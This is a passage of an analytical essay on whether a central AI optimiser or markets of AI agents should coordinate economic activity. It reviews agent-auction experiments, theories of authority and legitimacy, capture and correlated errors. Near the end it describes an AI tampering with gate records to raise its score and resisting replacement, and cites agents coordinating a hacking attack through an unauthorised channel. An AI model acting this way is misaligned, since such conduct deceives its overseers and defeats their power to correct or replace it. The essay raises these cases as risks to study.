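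The scoring also mixes up total output with what is left for consumers. In the earlier steel example, an economy had to make 125 tonnes to have 100 left over, but this scoring would count all 125 towards the demand for 100. Another error favours the markets by letting their firms produce without buying any inputs.

In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 67% and 78% in the two markets. But only the planner had a rule that protected essential goods, so the gap reflects that rule as well as planning. The markets had no strategic reserves, emergency purchases or rationing, all of which real market economies use.

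The simulation separately tests honesty by having agents exaggerate their needs by 15% to 140%. Lying doesn't benefit them, but the test makes lying unattractive by imposing heavy penalties based on an audit that agents can't corrupt, and by having all the agents lie at once. Each agent's allocation is its request divided by the average request, so if everyone doubles their request, nobody gets any more. A test of incentive compatibility would have one agent lie while the others told the truth.

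Adding more worlds can't correct these problems, because every world has the same built-in advantages. Fernández Salguero proposes giving both sides the same factories, delays and need for inputs, and letting firms enter new industries. An independent team would then design some of the test worlds after both sides had finished their code.

### Auctions and routers in a one-owner team

In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) studied whether an owner could use an auction to divide work among AI agents. They start from a simple model, which we can illustrate with our own numbers. Suppose a finished task is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 a try and can do half of all tasks. An expensive agent costs $4 a try and can do 80%, and its successes are independent of the cheap agent's.

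- Always using the cheap agent earns 0.5 × 10 − 1 = $4 on average.
- Always using the expensive agent earns 0.8 × 10 − 4 = $4.
- Always using both earns 0.9 × 10 − 5 = $4.

If each agent can predict with certainty whether it will succeed, an auction can do better. It uses the cheap agent whenever that agent can do the task, the expensive one when only that agent can, and neither when both would fail. This earns 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 = $6.90. A central router with the same information would also earn $6.90, so the gain depends on what information the agents have about themselves and whether anyone can get them to reveal it.

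Fradkin and Krishnan tested how well six models released in 2025 could predict their own success and token use on 93 software repairs. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI companies charge for. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 80.6% of the repairs, but GPT-5.2's average estimate of its chance of success was 63.2%, and Gemini's was 92.9%. Gemini also predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens and used about 56,000.

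Errors like these distort an auction. An agent that pays a $2 penalty for failure breaks even at a bid of

(running cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

where p is its chance of success. With a running cost of 10 cents, Gemini's average estimate gives a bid of 26 cents and GPT-5.2's gives $1.32. The right bid for both would be 61 cents. In a simulated auction that accepted bids below a random limit between $0 and $1, Gemini won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they were equally good at the work.

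Giving the models their past results raised their average estimate of their success rate from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true average of 79.0%. Their average profit in the auction barely changed, because they still couldn't predict well enough which tasks they would solve.

The researchers then had models do 50 of the repairs, with up to two attempts at each.

| How the work was assigned | Repairs solved out of 50 |
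|---|---|
| Auction among six models, first run | 29 |
| Same auction, second run | 23 |
| Auction with models told their past results | 28 |
| Central router choosing among the six | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |

Central assignment led the matched comparison by 27 to 23. But two runs of the same auction differed by six, so a lead of four could easily be due to chance. The tools mattered more than the method of assignment, since GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 when it could run tests and revise its work.

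Krishnan reports an experiment in *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a post on his blog Strange Loop Canon. He gave 15 tasks in coding, reasoning and synthesis to a market of three models, to one strong model alone, and to a hub that split up each task, sent the pieces to three workers, criticised the answers and revised them.

| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
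| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Planning hub | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The hub cost four times as much as the market and did worse. The market's biggest lead was in reasoning, where it scored 7.1 and the hub 5.2. Much of that lead came from one probability problem that only the market solved. Krishnan attributes the market's success to retries, because another model could take over after a bad first answer. A hub could also hand a failed task to another model, so the trial partly compares retrying a task with splitting it up. The market also depended on a central judge to mark answers and update the models' reputations. A single model working alone did best on coding, where it helps to keep the whole design in view.

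*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gradually shifts decisions from a central controller to the agents and finds that no division of control is best for every kind of task. Some kinds have a clearly better division, while performance on others hardly changes. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents learn to bid for the next turn in a task that involves crafting an iron pickaxe. They earned an average reward of 41.5, against 25.4 for the best of three other methods. This suggests that training can make bids more useful, though the comparison covers only one task.

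*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) argues for a central controller, which it says produces a coherent plan, reduces communication and lets people follow and correct the process. It also notes that agents in such systems act only when the controller assigns them a task. These benefits may therefore not extend to agents that can act for their own owners.

### When an auction matches an ideal coordinator

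The system in *Economy of Minds* has no controller. Its agents run on the same language model but have different instructions. At each step, the agents whose instructions fit the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.

Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 7, and the finished answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the solver. The solver receives 7 from the checker, and the checker collects the 10. Their profits are 3, 2 and 3, so the agents that did the earlier steps also share in the reward for the answer. The system deletes agents that go bankrupt and makes altered copies of rich ones.

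Bankruptcy removes agents that bid more than their actions earn. If an agent bids far less than its actions earn, a newcomer can outbid it and still profit. Over time, the surviving bids should approach the true value of letting each agent act.

If bids become accurate in every situation that can arise, the auction approaches an ideal coordinator, which always picks the agent whose action is worth most. Suppose no bid is wrong by more than β. The auction can pick a worse agent only if that agent's bid is too high, the best agent's bid is too low, or both, so a single choice loses at most 2β. Over ten choices with β at 0.01, the total loss is at most 0.2. If β shrinks towards zero with experience, so does the average loss per choice.

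The condition is hard to meet. In the experiments, each agent has one fixed bid, even though its action may be valuable in one situation and nearly useless in another. The theorem shows only that the auction can come close to an ideal central planner, not that markets do better than one.

On a set of mathematics problems, the best run scored 57.0% and the average run 43.9%, compared with 51.9% reported for the same model working alone. On financial research, the average was 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools. *Economy of Minds* criticises central orchestrators as bottlenecks but doesn't include one among its baselines.

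All these agents belong to one system, and their wealth is only a way of keeping score. According to the theory, an agent that cheats by repeatedly overbidding goes bankrupt, but a group of cheating agents can survive by paying one another as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money. Rival owners would have more reason to form such a group.

### Traders with private information

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders different pieces of information and told each to maximise its own profit. The traders took turns buying and selling shares that pay 1 if the answer to a question is Yes and 0 if it is No.

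In one version, each trader sees one of three signals, and the answer is Yes only if all three are Yes. Each signal has an even chance of being Yes, so the answer has a 1/8 chance of being Yes. If the first trader sees a Yes and cares only about the current round, they will move the price to the updated chance, 1/4. The second trader can infer the first signal from that price, and moves it to 1/2 after seeing another Yes. The third can infer both earlier signals, and moves the price to 1 after seeing a third Yes.

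The hardest version needs more steps. Each of the three traders sees the other two traders' signals but not their own, and the answer is Yes only if exactly two signals are Yes. If all three are Yes, the answer is No.

1. The first trader sees two Yes signals and sets the price at 1/2. This tells the others that the second and third signals aren't both No, since the price would then be 0.
2. The second trader also sees two Yes signals and leaves the price at 1/2. If the third signal had been No, this trader would have known that the second was Yes, and so would have known the answer.
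3. The third trader can conclude that the third signal is Yes. All three are therefore Yes, the answer is No, and the price should fall to 0.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in the first wave. The median price of the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 when all three signals had to be Yes and were, and 0.5 in the hardest version, which is no better than chance. In April 2026 he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where prices tended to stay near 0.5 instead of strongly favoring the wrong answer. People in similar experiments also rarely get beyond two steps of this kind of reasoning.

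A centre could work out the answer immediately if the traders honestly reported all three signals, but they had a reason to keep their signals to themselves. In 99% of markets where they could post public comments, those comments were on average much shorter than their private notes, and allowing comments didn't make prices more accurate. An AI centre that asked such agents for their information might get similarly unhelpful replies. More capable traders also made larger profits, which supports the worry that people with better agents will get better deals.

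### Barter with a planner and with money

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas gave each AI agent one good and the goal of getting another. Barter worked with only a few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A central planner improved the results slightly, and letting agents write IOUs didn't help much. When Krishnan and Imas added an exchange with money, every agent got the good it wanted.

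Krishnan and Imas conclude that a hierarchy without a common unit of account isn't enough. But the planner only had to ask each agent what it had and wanted, then tell each owner where to send its good. With eight agents, that takes eight reports and eight instructions, while the exchange handled 46 messages. The planner's failure is therefore evidence about how this planner and its agents worked together, not evidence that central planning needs money. The exchange was also a central institution, which the experimenters built because the agents didn't invent money themselves.

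The agents in this experiment had their own aims, but those aims didn't conflict. An agent that gave away its apples lost nothing it wanted. At the loading dock, by contrast, timetable Y makes B and C worse off than timetable Z would.

### A test with conflicting interests

The best evidence here on conflicting interests comes from the experiments with the Democratic AI players, the taxed workers and Galanis's traders. Together they suggest that a centre can find rules that self-interested agents respond to well or vote for, and that AI agents withhold information when doing so is profitable. None of these three experiments has a central optimiser. In the trials with hubs and routers, a centre assigns the work, but the agents don't have owners with conflicting interests.

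A direct test could use the loading dock, with three AI agents that each learn one firm's values and earn only what that firm gains. In one version, a centre would choose the allocation with the highest total reported value. In a second, the centre would also charge VCG payments. In a third, the agents would bargain among themselves. B's agent could gain by lying to the first centre alone, but would have to collude with C's agent to gain by lying to the second. Researchers could let B's and C's agents talk beforehand and measure how often they collude, then let all three agents decide whether to keep to the hours they were given.

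## Who has the right to impose the plan

Even if the landlord's AI has measured everything correctly and timetable Y does have the highest total value, firms B and C still prefer Z. An experiment could show whether they would keep to Y, but not whether the landlord has the right to make them.

### The right to rule and the willingness to obey

People use "legitimate" in two senses. The sociologist Max Weber called a government legitimate if the people under it believed in its authority. Most philosophers mean that a government has a moral right to rule, which even a popular one might lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought that belief in a social order makes it more stable than self-interest or habit can. Acceptance therefore has practical value for a central optimiser, because agents who believe in its authority need less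 monitoring and fewer fines.

In 2021, IE University published a survey that asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would give some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. Of the respondents, 51% in Europe and 75% in China were in favour, while 60% in the United States were against. People were less receptive in a 2020 experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, which compared EU politicians deciding alone, an AI deciding alone, and the two deciding together. The 572 participants rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians alone, but they tended to see an AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

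People may be more comfortable with an AI that only makes proposals. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study with more than 5,000 people in Britain, an AI used participants' written opinions to draft group statements on divisive political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. None of these studies made people live with an AI's decision that went against them, which is the position B and C are in.

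Even lasting acceptance of the plan wouldn't settle who has the right to impose it. In *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy, fairness or efficiency.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave good results a larger role, because he saw authority as a service to the people under it. On his view, a genuine authority's instruction replaces reasons that a person would otherwise weigh. His test, the normal justification thesis, is whether you would act better on the reasons you already have by following the authority than by using your own judgement.

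A central optimiser easily passes Raz's test when agents only need to coordinate. If B and C want to meet to exchange pallets, each firm does better by following an announced time than by guessing. The test is harder to pass in Braess's network, where drivers do better as a group if they obey the plan and leave the shortcut empty. But if everyone else obeys, a single driver who takes the shortcut arrives in an hour instead of an hour and a half. The optimiser passes the test for that driver only if the driver has reasons other than saving time, such as a duty to do their share in an arrangement that helps them.

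At the dock, the answer depends on what would happen without the landlord's plan. If the firms would otherwise unload in the street for $1,000 each, B does better under Y, though it would do better still under X. If they would otherwise use Z, B loses $4,000 by following the plan. Raz's reasons can include moral ones, so someone might say that B ought to give up $4,000 when A would gain $12,000. But B can dispute this, and the AI's accuracy doesn't help settle it.

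Raz also recognised that some decisions belong to the people concerned. In the account he revised in *The Problem of Authority*, an authority is legitimate only over decisions where getting them right matters more than making them oneself. An AI might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but it would have no authority over whom she marries.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Stephen Darwall objects that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. If B would earn more by doing whatever A's logistics manager suggested, B would be wise to listen, but the manager would still have no right to give B orders. *Authority and Expertise* raises the practical difficulty that citizens in a diverse society may have reason to follow different experts. If B trusts one company's AI and C trusts a rival's, and the two compute different timetables, neither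 AI has authority over both firms.

### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor knows more about medicine than her patients do, but her right to operate comes mainly from their consent.

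In a debate on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund objected to the idea that economists should have more votes because they understand policy better. If being right were enough, he argued, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else if their views were correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether their views were correct. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses the builders of AI of making a similar argument. He says they present themselves as reluctant guardians with special knowledge of the danger, a role that requires concentrated power.

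Estlund's own condition is that a claim to expertise must be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken, though it needn't satisfy anyone crazy or vicious. He admits that the boundary needs work, but even a rough version separates what a central AI might claim about a plan's total from the claim that the total is what matters. Anyone can check that the column for Y adds up to 17, and a solver can often prove how close a bigger plan comes to the optimum. But B can doubt the second claim without being crazy or vicious, and no calculation will prove B wrong.

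### Reasons each firm can accept

John Rawls, the best-known defender of public justification, held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. He applied this idea to constitutional questions and basic justice, but some of his followers extend it to particular decisions. One version requires that everyone be able to accept the same reasons for a decision. The reason "Y has the highest total" fails this requirement, because a reasonable person could prefer a majority vote or the rule that protects the worst-off firm.

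Another version only requires people to agree on the decision, each for their own reasons. Compensation then matters, because once A has paid B and C slightly more than they lose by giving up Z, all three of the landlord's possible rules favour Y, so supporters of each rule can accept it.

Compensation still doesn't give the landlord a right he lacked before. If a stranger repaints your front door while you are out and leaves $500 on the mat, you may be better off, but he shouldn't have done it. The payment also covers only the people listed in the table. If Y makes B's staff work nights, B's figures include their overtime pay but perhaps not how much they value being at home.

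### An equal say

Many democratic theorists hold that even a well-justified decision is legitimate only if the people it binds could take an equal part in making it. If each firm at the dock has one vote and nobody pays compensation, B and C choose Z, and the three firms together earn $5,000 less than under Y. Someone who puts an equal say first has to accept that loss. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's test fails to capture what makes a democracy legitimate. He points out that a democracy has no sharp division between the people who make the rules and the people who must follow them.

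Estlund doubts that fairness alone explains why democratic laws bind people. A coin toss is also fair, and much cheaper than an election, but few people would accept laws made that way. He thinks a democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to reach better decisions than chance would. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't free a convicted prisoner he believes is innocent, even if he is right, because a proper trial is fairly reliable and its verdict binds him.

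This argument allows a democratic procedure to use AI. If an optimiser's forecasts helped a legislature make fewer mistakes, they would strengthen its claim to obedience, much as forensic evidence strengthens a court's.

Somebody must also decide who gets a vote. Krier recalls that residents of his former neighbourhood in London, unhappy about congestion, kept cars from driving through it at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. A vote among residents gives an equal say to only some of the people such a restriction burdens.

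### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher extends Estlund's worry to software. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. People may adopt each program because it is faster or more accurate than they are, and end up subject to decisions they can neither understand nor influence. Danaher holds that a legitimate procedure must let people understand it and take part in it, so he thinks good results don't remove the threat.

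Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. The method wastes less and moves stock faster, but the workers can't find anything without the software. They know what the system is for, but he argues that such general knowledge wouldn't be enough in government, where people must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind decisions that bind them.

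He sees three obstacles to making such systems understandable. Companies and governments keep many programs secret. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules, often with no way to explain them. Programmers build programs on top of other programs until hardly anyone can follow the whole. The dock calculation uses only nine numbers, so B can redo it by hand. The operator of a port with thousands of firms and a learned objective function could tell B little more than that B's early start raises the score.

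Danaher opposes simply dismantling these systems, because software can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he doubts that human review alone would solve the problem, since a reviewer who can't understand a plan has little basis for overruling it.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity makes a system illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that critics need a different argument. That may be right about algorithms, but a landlord who uses one still has the same duties to his tenants.

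### Explanation and appeal

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that those who hold power must have the authority to use it and must follow proper procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to tell whether they meet both conditions. Lazar applies this to what he calls "Automatic Authorities", computer systems that people use to determine what others may know and have, and what their options will be. On this argument, the landlord owes an explanation to everyone at the dock, including A, which has no complaint about Y.

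In a useful explanation, the AI would tell B that it chooses the option with the highest total value, that it recorded Z as worth $6,000 to B, and that it would have chosen Z if that figure had been above $11,000. B could then correct a wrong entry or challenge the rule. But B would also learn how much it would have to exaggerate to get Z, though VCG payments would remove the incentive to do so. A full explanation would also reveal what A reported, which A may not want its rivals to know.

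European law already gives individuals a right to something similar. A phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough.

Appeals are harder when the decision is a joint plan. If the woman wins her case, she may get a phone contract, and no other customer loses one. If B wins an appeal and the AI switches to Z, A goes from $12,000 to nothing, so A deserves a hearing too. In a plan for thousands of agents, one successful appeal might change the instructions of hundreds. The centre could often leave the plan in place and compensate the wronged agent, but that agent needs someone outside the centre who can order the payment.

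### Markets and officials impose outcomes too

The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities also boss people, and that a panel of economists that blocked a tariff would be stopping the majority from bossing consumers. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that majorities and expert panels both boss people. He added that some bosses can be legitimate, and that he meant "What makes you boss?" as a real question.

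Market outcomes can also be imposed on people without their consent. Nobody votes on the rent that forces a family out of its flat, and nobody can trace all the decisions that produced it, but the police will still enforce the eviction. So it would be unfair to require everyone's consent to a central plan while assuming that existing property rights need no justification. This argument answers critics who think only planners coerce people, but it doesn't give any planner a right to rule.

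The comparison with human officials is less favourable to AI. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes government institutions as places where officials with different judgements and incentives contest decisions, and argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. An engineer ordered to cut off a town's electricity can refuse or warn a newspaper. A central optimiser that operates the switches directly removes that chance, which matters most if whoever controls the optimiser means harm.

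### Voting on the objective

If B can reasonably reject the landlord's rule, perhaps the firms should choose the rule themselves and let the AI do the calculation. Stone and Mittelstadt find this kind of democratic authorisation more promising for automated decisions than theories based on consent or public reason, though it also has difficulties.

Suppose the firms vote on a rule before they know who will need the dock most. Over three weeks, each firm will be once in A's position, once in B's and once in C's. If the AI always picks the timetable with the highest total, each firm gets 12 + 2 + 3 = 17 (in thousands of dollars). If the firms vote on the timetable every week, Z always wins and each gets 0 + 6 + 6 = 12. A rule that protects the worst-off firm also gives each 12. All three would vote for the highest total, so B would have agreed in advance to the weeks it loses. But if A always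 has the most at stake, B and C lose every week and have no reason to vote for that rule unless A pays them.

The division of labour suits problems where people can state the objective briefly and the remaining choices are technical, such as running a power grid at the lowest cost. Even there, the technical choices can matter a good deal. PJM's penalty prices, for example, push up the cost of its electricity, and no electorate voted on them.

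For a whole economy, voters would have to weigh health against housing, and people alive now against later generations, before they knew what plan each set of weights would produce. The AI could help by computing several plans with different weights for voters to compare. Whoever selected those plans would have a lot of influence, as the theorems on combining preferences suggest, so opposition parties should be able to have the AI compute plans using their own weights. Voters would also have to be able to change the objective later, even if the current plan scored very well on the existing one.

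### Consent and exit

Voluntary systems avoid much of the difficulty. If the three firms signed leases that let the landlord's AI choose the timetable with the highest total, B has little ground to complain when it gets Y.

But the firms' signatures count as consent only if they knew what they were signing. John Locke argued that people consent to a government merely by enjoying its benefits. Estlund answers that nobody can consent without realising it, because consent is required so that people can decide whether to be under an authority. His answer matters for personal AI agents, which might accept terms on their owners' behalf many times a day. An owner who tells her agent to find cheap deliveries has probably agreed to wait in for a parcel, but she hasn't agreed to let a delivery network plan the rest of her week.

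Agents also need a bearable way to refuse. B can turn down the landlord's terms if there is another dock nearby, but otherwise B may have signed only because it needed somewhere to unload. Nobody can opt out of a city's traffic plan and still drive on its roads, so a plan on that scale needs some basis other than consent.

Estlund suggests that a refusal to consent can sometimes be void, just as consent given under threat is. If the warehouse is on fire and the landlord tells B to move its lorry away from the gate, B has to move it whatever the lease says. It would be hard to call B's refusal void when B is asked to give up $4,000 so that the three firms' total can rise by $5,000.

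## Concentrated power, shared errors and catastrophic harm

Even if B and C accept the authority of the landlord's AI, the arrangement could still fail. The landlord could change the rule later, the AI could make a mistake that affects all three firms at once, or it could pursue something nobody asked for.

### Small changes to the weights

Whoever sets the objective can shift a lot of money by changing it slightly. If the landlord lowers A's weight from 60% to 55% of the others', the plan switches from Y to Z and A loses $12,000 a week. A would pay up to that amount to stop the change, while B and C together would gain only $7,000 from it.

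In a plan for three firms, somebody would notice a changed weight in the objective. In a plan for a whole country, the change might earn one company $5 million and cost each of a million households $5. No household would spend an afternoon looking for it, but the company could afford a team of lobbyists to defend it. Economists call it capture when an institution meant to serve everyone serves the few who have the most at stake. Critics would also need data held by the centre to show who had lost.

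Lobbyists capture parliaments and regulators too. Under a single plan they need to win over only one office, although journalists can also monitor one office more easily than many.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect economic centralisation to affect politics in two main ways. Large firms have more to gain from lobbying and more money to spend on it. If those firms also run the AI systems that people use to search for and summarise news, they can influence what voters know. A slower effect may come through education, because people who expect AI to do their thinking may invest less in skills that also help them take part in politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research finding that American policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. This finding is a reason to worry about concentrated wealth, but it doesn't measure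 what central AI would add. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether people can hold the powerful to account.

### Promises that no court can enforce

Suppose the three firms earn $12,000 a week between them by scheduling their own lorries, and the landlord's AI would raise this to $17,000. He offers to run it for a fee of $1,000 a week. The firms accept and dismiss their dispatchers. Hiring and training new ones would cost $260,000, or $5,000 a week spread over a year. Leaving the plan would now give the firms only $7,000 a week in the first year, so the landlord can raise his fee to almost $10,000 before leaving becomes more profitable for them. At a fee of $9,000 they keep $8,000, which is $4,000 less than they earned before joining.

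Firms that foresee this will refuse the original offer, and everyone loses the $5,000 gain. A lease that caps the fee solves the problem if a court will enforce it, but when the centre is the state, no court has the power to enforce the cap against it.

Acemoglu uses the term "political Coase theorem" for the idea that politics can escape this problem. If bargaining were free and promises were binding, rulers would always choose the policy with the largest total benefit, because the people who gained from it could pay them to do so. In reality, a ruler who takes the payment can still change the policy later, and a ruler who gives up power in return for a pension can't be sure of receiving it. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to make binding promises. This held even when some players could commit more than others,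 and when using those commitments meant redistributing political power. The players had far less at stake than a government does, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large its effects would be.

A fast transfer of power makes the problem worse. A group that expects to lose most of its power soon may fight now, since its rivals can't credibly promise to treat it well afterwards. Some theories explain coups and civil wars this way. Handing an economy to a central AI over a few months could create the same fear, whereas a gradual transfer would let agents keep enough power to punish the first broken promise.

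### Rewarding what the centre can count

An honest centre can still do harm by rewarding the wrong thing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. She may work harder, but may also spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

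Suppose a warehouse worker moves pallets, which the centre counts, and maintains the lifts, which it can't observe. If the count is accurate, their formula for the best bonus reduces to

bonus = b₁ − k·b₂

b₁ is what an extra hour of moving pallets is worth, b₂ is what an extra hour of maintenance is worth, and k is how much maintenance the worker drops for each extra hour on pallets. With b₁ at $60, b₂ at $100 and k at one half, the best bonus is $10 an hour, although the work itself is worth $60. If k were 0.7, the best bonus would be −$10, so the centre should discourage work that is valuable in itself. If the count is inaccurate and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

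In an extreme case, the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring, and the warehouse earns nothing without maintenance. Suppose the worker works eight hours for a fixed wage, two on the lifts and six on pallets, and earns the warehouse $360. Any bonus for pallets makes the worker stop maintenance, and the lifts break down. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in such cases, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

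This result holds only if the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus and follow instructions about how to divide their time. People often will, but an AI agent whose owner has trained it only to maximise a score may not. In that case, the centre can't fix the problem by weakening the incentive.

Dividing the jobs works better in that case. One agent could move pallets for a bonus while another maintains the lifts for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should make jobs differ as much as possible in how easy they are to measure. Ownership is another remedy, since an agent who owns the lifts loses money by neglecting them. This may be why McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay.

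All these examples come from market economies, so the multitask problem isn't unique to central planning. It is more serious for a central optimiser because the objective function is a measure. If the function counts pallets and leaves out the state of the lifts, the centre will order everyone to skip maintenance. Honest, obedient agents make this worse because they carry out the order. Better sensors would help, but they would also increase surveillance. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists both surveillance and the gaming of metrics among the dangers of comprehensive AI planning.

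### When ten ports make the same mistake

Only under certain conditions are many separate plans safer than one because their errors average out. Suppose ten ports each have a 10% chance of a planning error that closes them for a week. On average one port closes, whether they plan separately or follow one plan. If the open ports can take the cargo of up to three closed ones, some cargo has nowhere to go when four or more close.

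| Source of the errors | Average number of ports closed | Chance that four or more close |
|---|---|---|
| Each port's error is independent | 1 | 1.3% |
| Half of each port's risk is shared | 1 | 5.1% |
| All ten follow one plan | 1 | 10% |

A central plan may also make fewer mistakes, because it can draw on data from every port. With a 2% chance of error, the average number of closed ports would fall from 1 to 0.2, but the chance of four or more closing would still be higher than with independent errors. The centre would need an error rate below 1.3% to do better on both measures. After a mistake, though, the centre can fix every port with one correction.

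Ten ports that run copies of one AI may belong in the last row even if they have ten different owners. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, list correlated failures as a risk of similar AI systems. They also point out that developers have a strong reason to sell copies of a model, because they can spread the huge cost of training it over millions of them. Krier accepts that many personal agents may descend from "a few common foundational ancestors".

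How much this matters depends on where the errors come from. If a sensor breaks at one port, only that port's copy receives bad data, so the errors remain separate. If the model learned a false rule about storms in training, every copy will apply it, and the same trick may fool them all. Suppose n forecasts have the same error variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

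σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When the correlation between forecasters' errors (ρ) is 0.5, the average of a thousand forecasts is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent ones. More copies would barely improve the average, but a forecaster who uses a different method might. Decentralisation therefore protects against shared errors only to the extent that agents differ in their models, data or methods.

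### An optimiser with its own aims

Even with a good objective function and an honest landlord, the AI may not pursue the intended objective. Developers train an AI by rewarding good behaviour, but several different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. For example, an AI that aims for the highest true value and one that aims for the highest recorded value would choose the same timetables while people keep the records. If the AI that aims for recorded value later controls the gate sensors, it could raise its score by changing the records instead of improving the timetable.

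Publishing the objective function doesn't rule this out, because the system may have learned a different objective. Good behaviour in a trial doesn't rule it out either, particularly if the AI can tell that it is being tested. An AI with almost any long-term aim might also have a reason to prevent people from replacing it, since its replacement might pursue a different aim. We can't infer from this how likely an AI is to learn such an aim, but people would have few ways to correct a central optimiser that controls the gates, the records and the power supply.

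Krier uses this danger to argue for decentralisation. He says failure in a single central AI would be catastrophic, whereas millions of user-agent pairs form a "massive parallel experiment" that can correct itself. This works if failures stay small and separate, but failures among many agents can also combine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a case in which AI agents coordinated a hacking attack through an unauthorised message board.

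### Harms that nobody can price or reverse

The best safety argument for a centre is that some acts must never happen, and bargaining can't reliably prevent them. Suppose a laboratory's experiments carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a pathogen that kills 10 million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. But a laboratory worth $1 billion can pay at most $1 billion in damages, so its expected damages are only $100,000 a year. It will carry on if the experiments earn more than that. Most of the people at risk don't know they need to bargain with the laboratory beforehand, and the victims can't do so afterwards.

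Competition can also reward dangerous choices. Suppose two companies are racing to release a product, and the first will earn $100 million. If both run a six-month safety test, each has an even chance of winning and expects $50 million. A company that skips the test alone is sure to win, so both skip it. Their chances are then even again, but everyone else bears the risk. A rule that makes both run the test would leave those chances unchanged. Hammond and colleagues make the related point that AI agents can come into conflict when their owners' interests diverge, even if every agent serves its owner faithfully.

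Independent judgement, which protected the ten ports, increases the risk when a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous technology is safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single authority with the same error rate would have a 5% chance of releasing it.

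The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own position. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a very capable AI. A singleton could stop arms races and enforce a ban everywhere, whereas a national ban may only move the banned research abroad. But if a singleton had bad aims, no rival could resist it and people would have nowhere to escape to.

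A singleton doesn't have to be a central optimiser, since an agency could have final authority over pathogens and leave timetables to the firms. Even Krier, who argues against central planning, leaves bans on catastrophic acts to the state. I think the safety argument supports a central power to forbid a short list of acts, but gives no reason for the same body to decide who uses the loading dock. Even this narrow power is a serious one, because an agency that must find every secret laboratory needs to monitor much of what people do.

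### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What the plan loses |
|---|---|---|
| Different bodies set the objective, hold the data and carry out the plan | Capture and broken promises | Time, when conditions change |
| Independent audit | Hidden changes to the objective and aims nobody chose | Good plans that auditors can't check |
| Appeal | Harms that the centre doesn't measure | Spare capacity, and some stability |
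| Limited mandate | The spread of power and of shared errors | Gains from planning across the limit |
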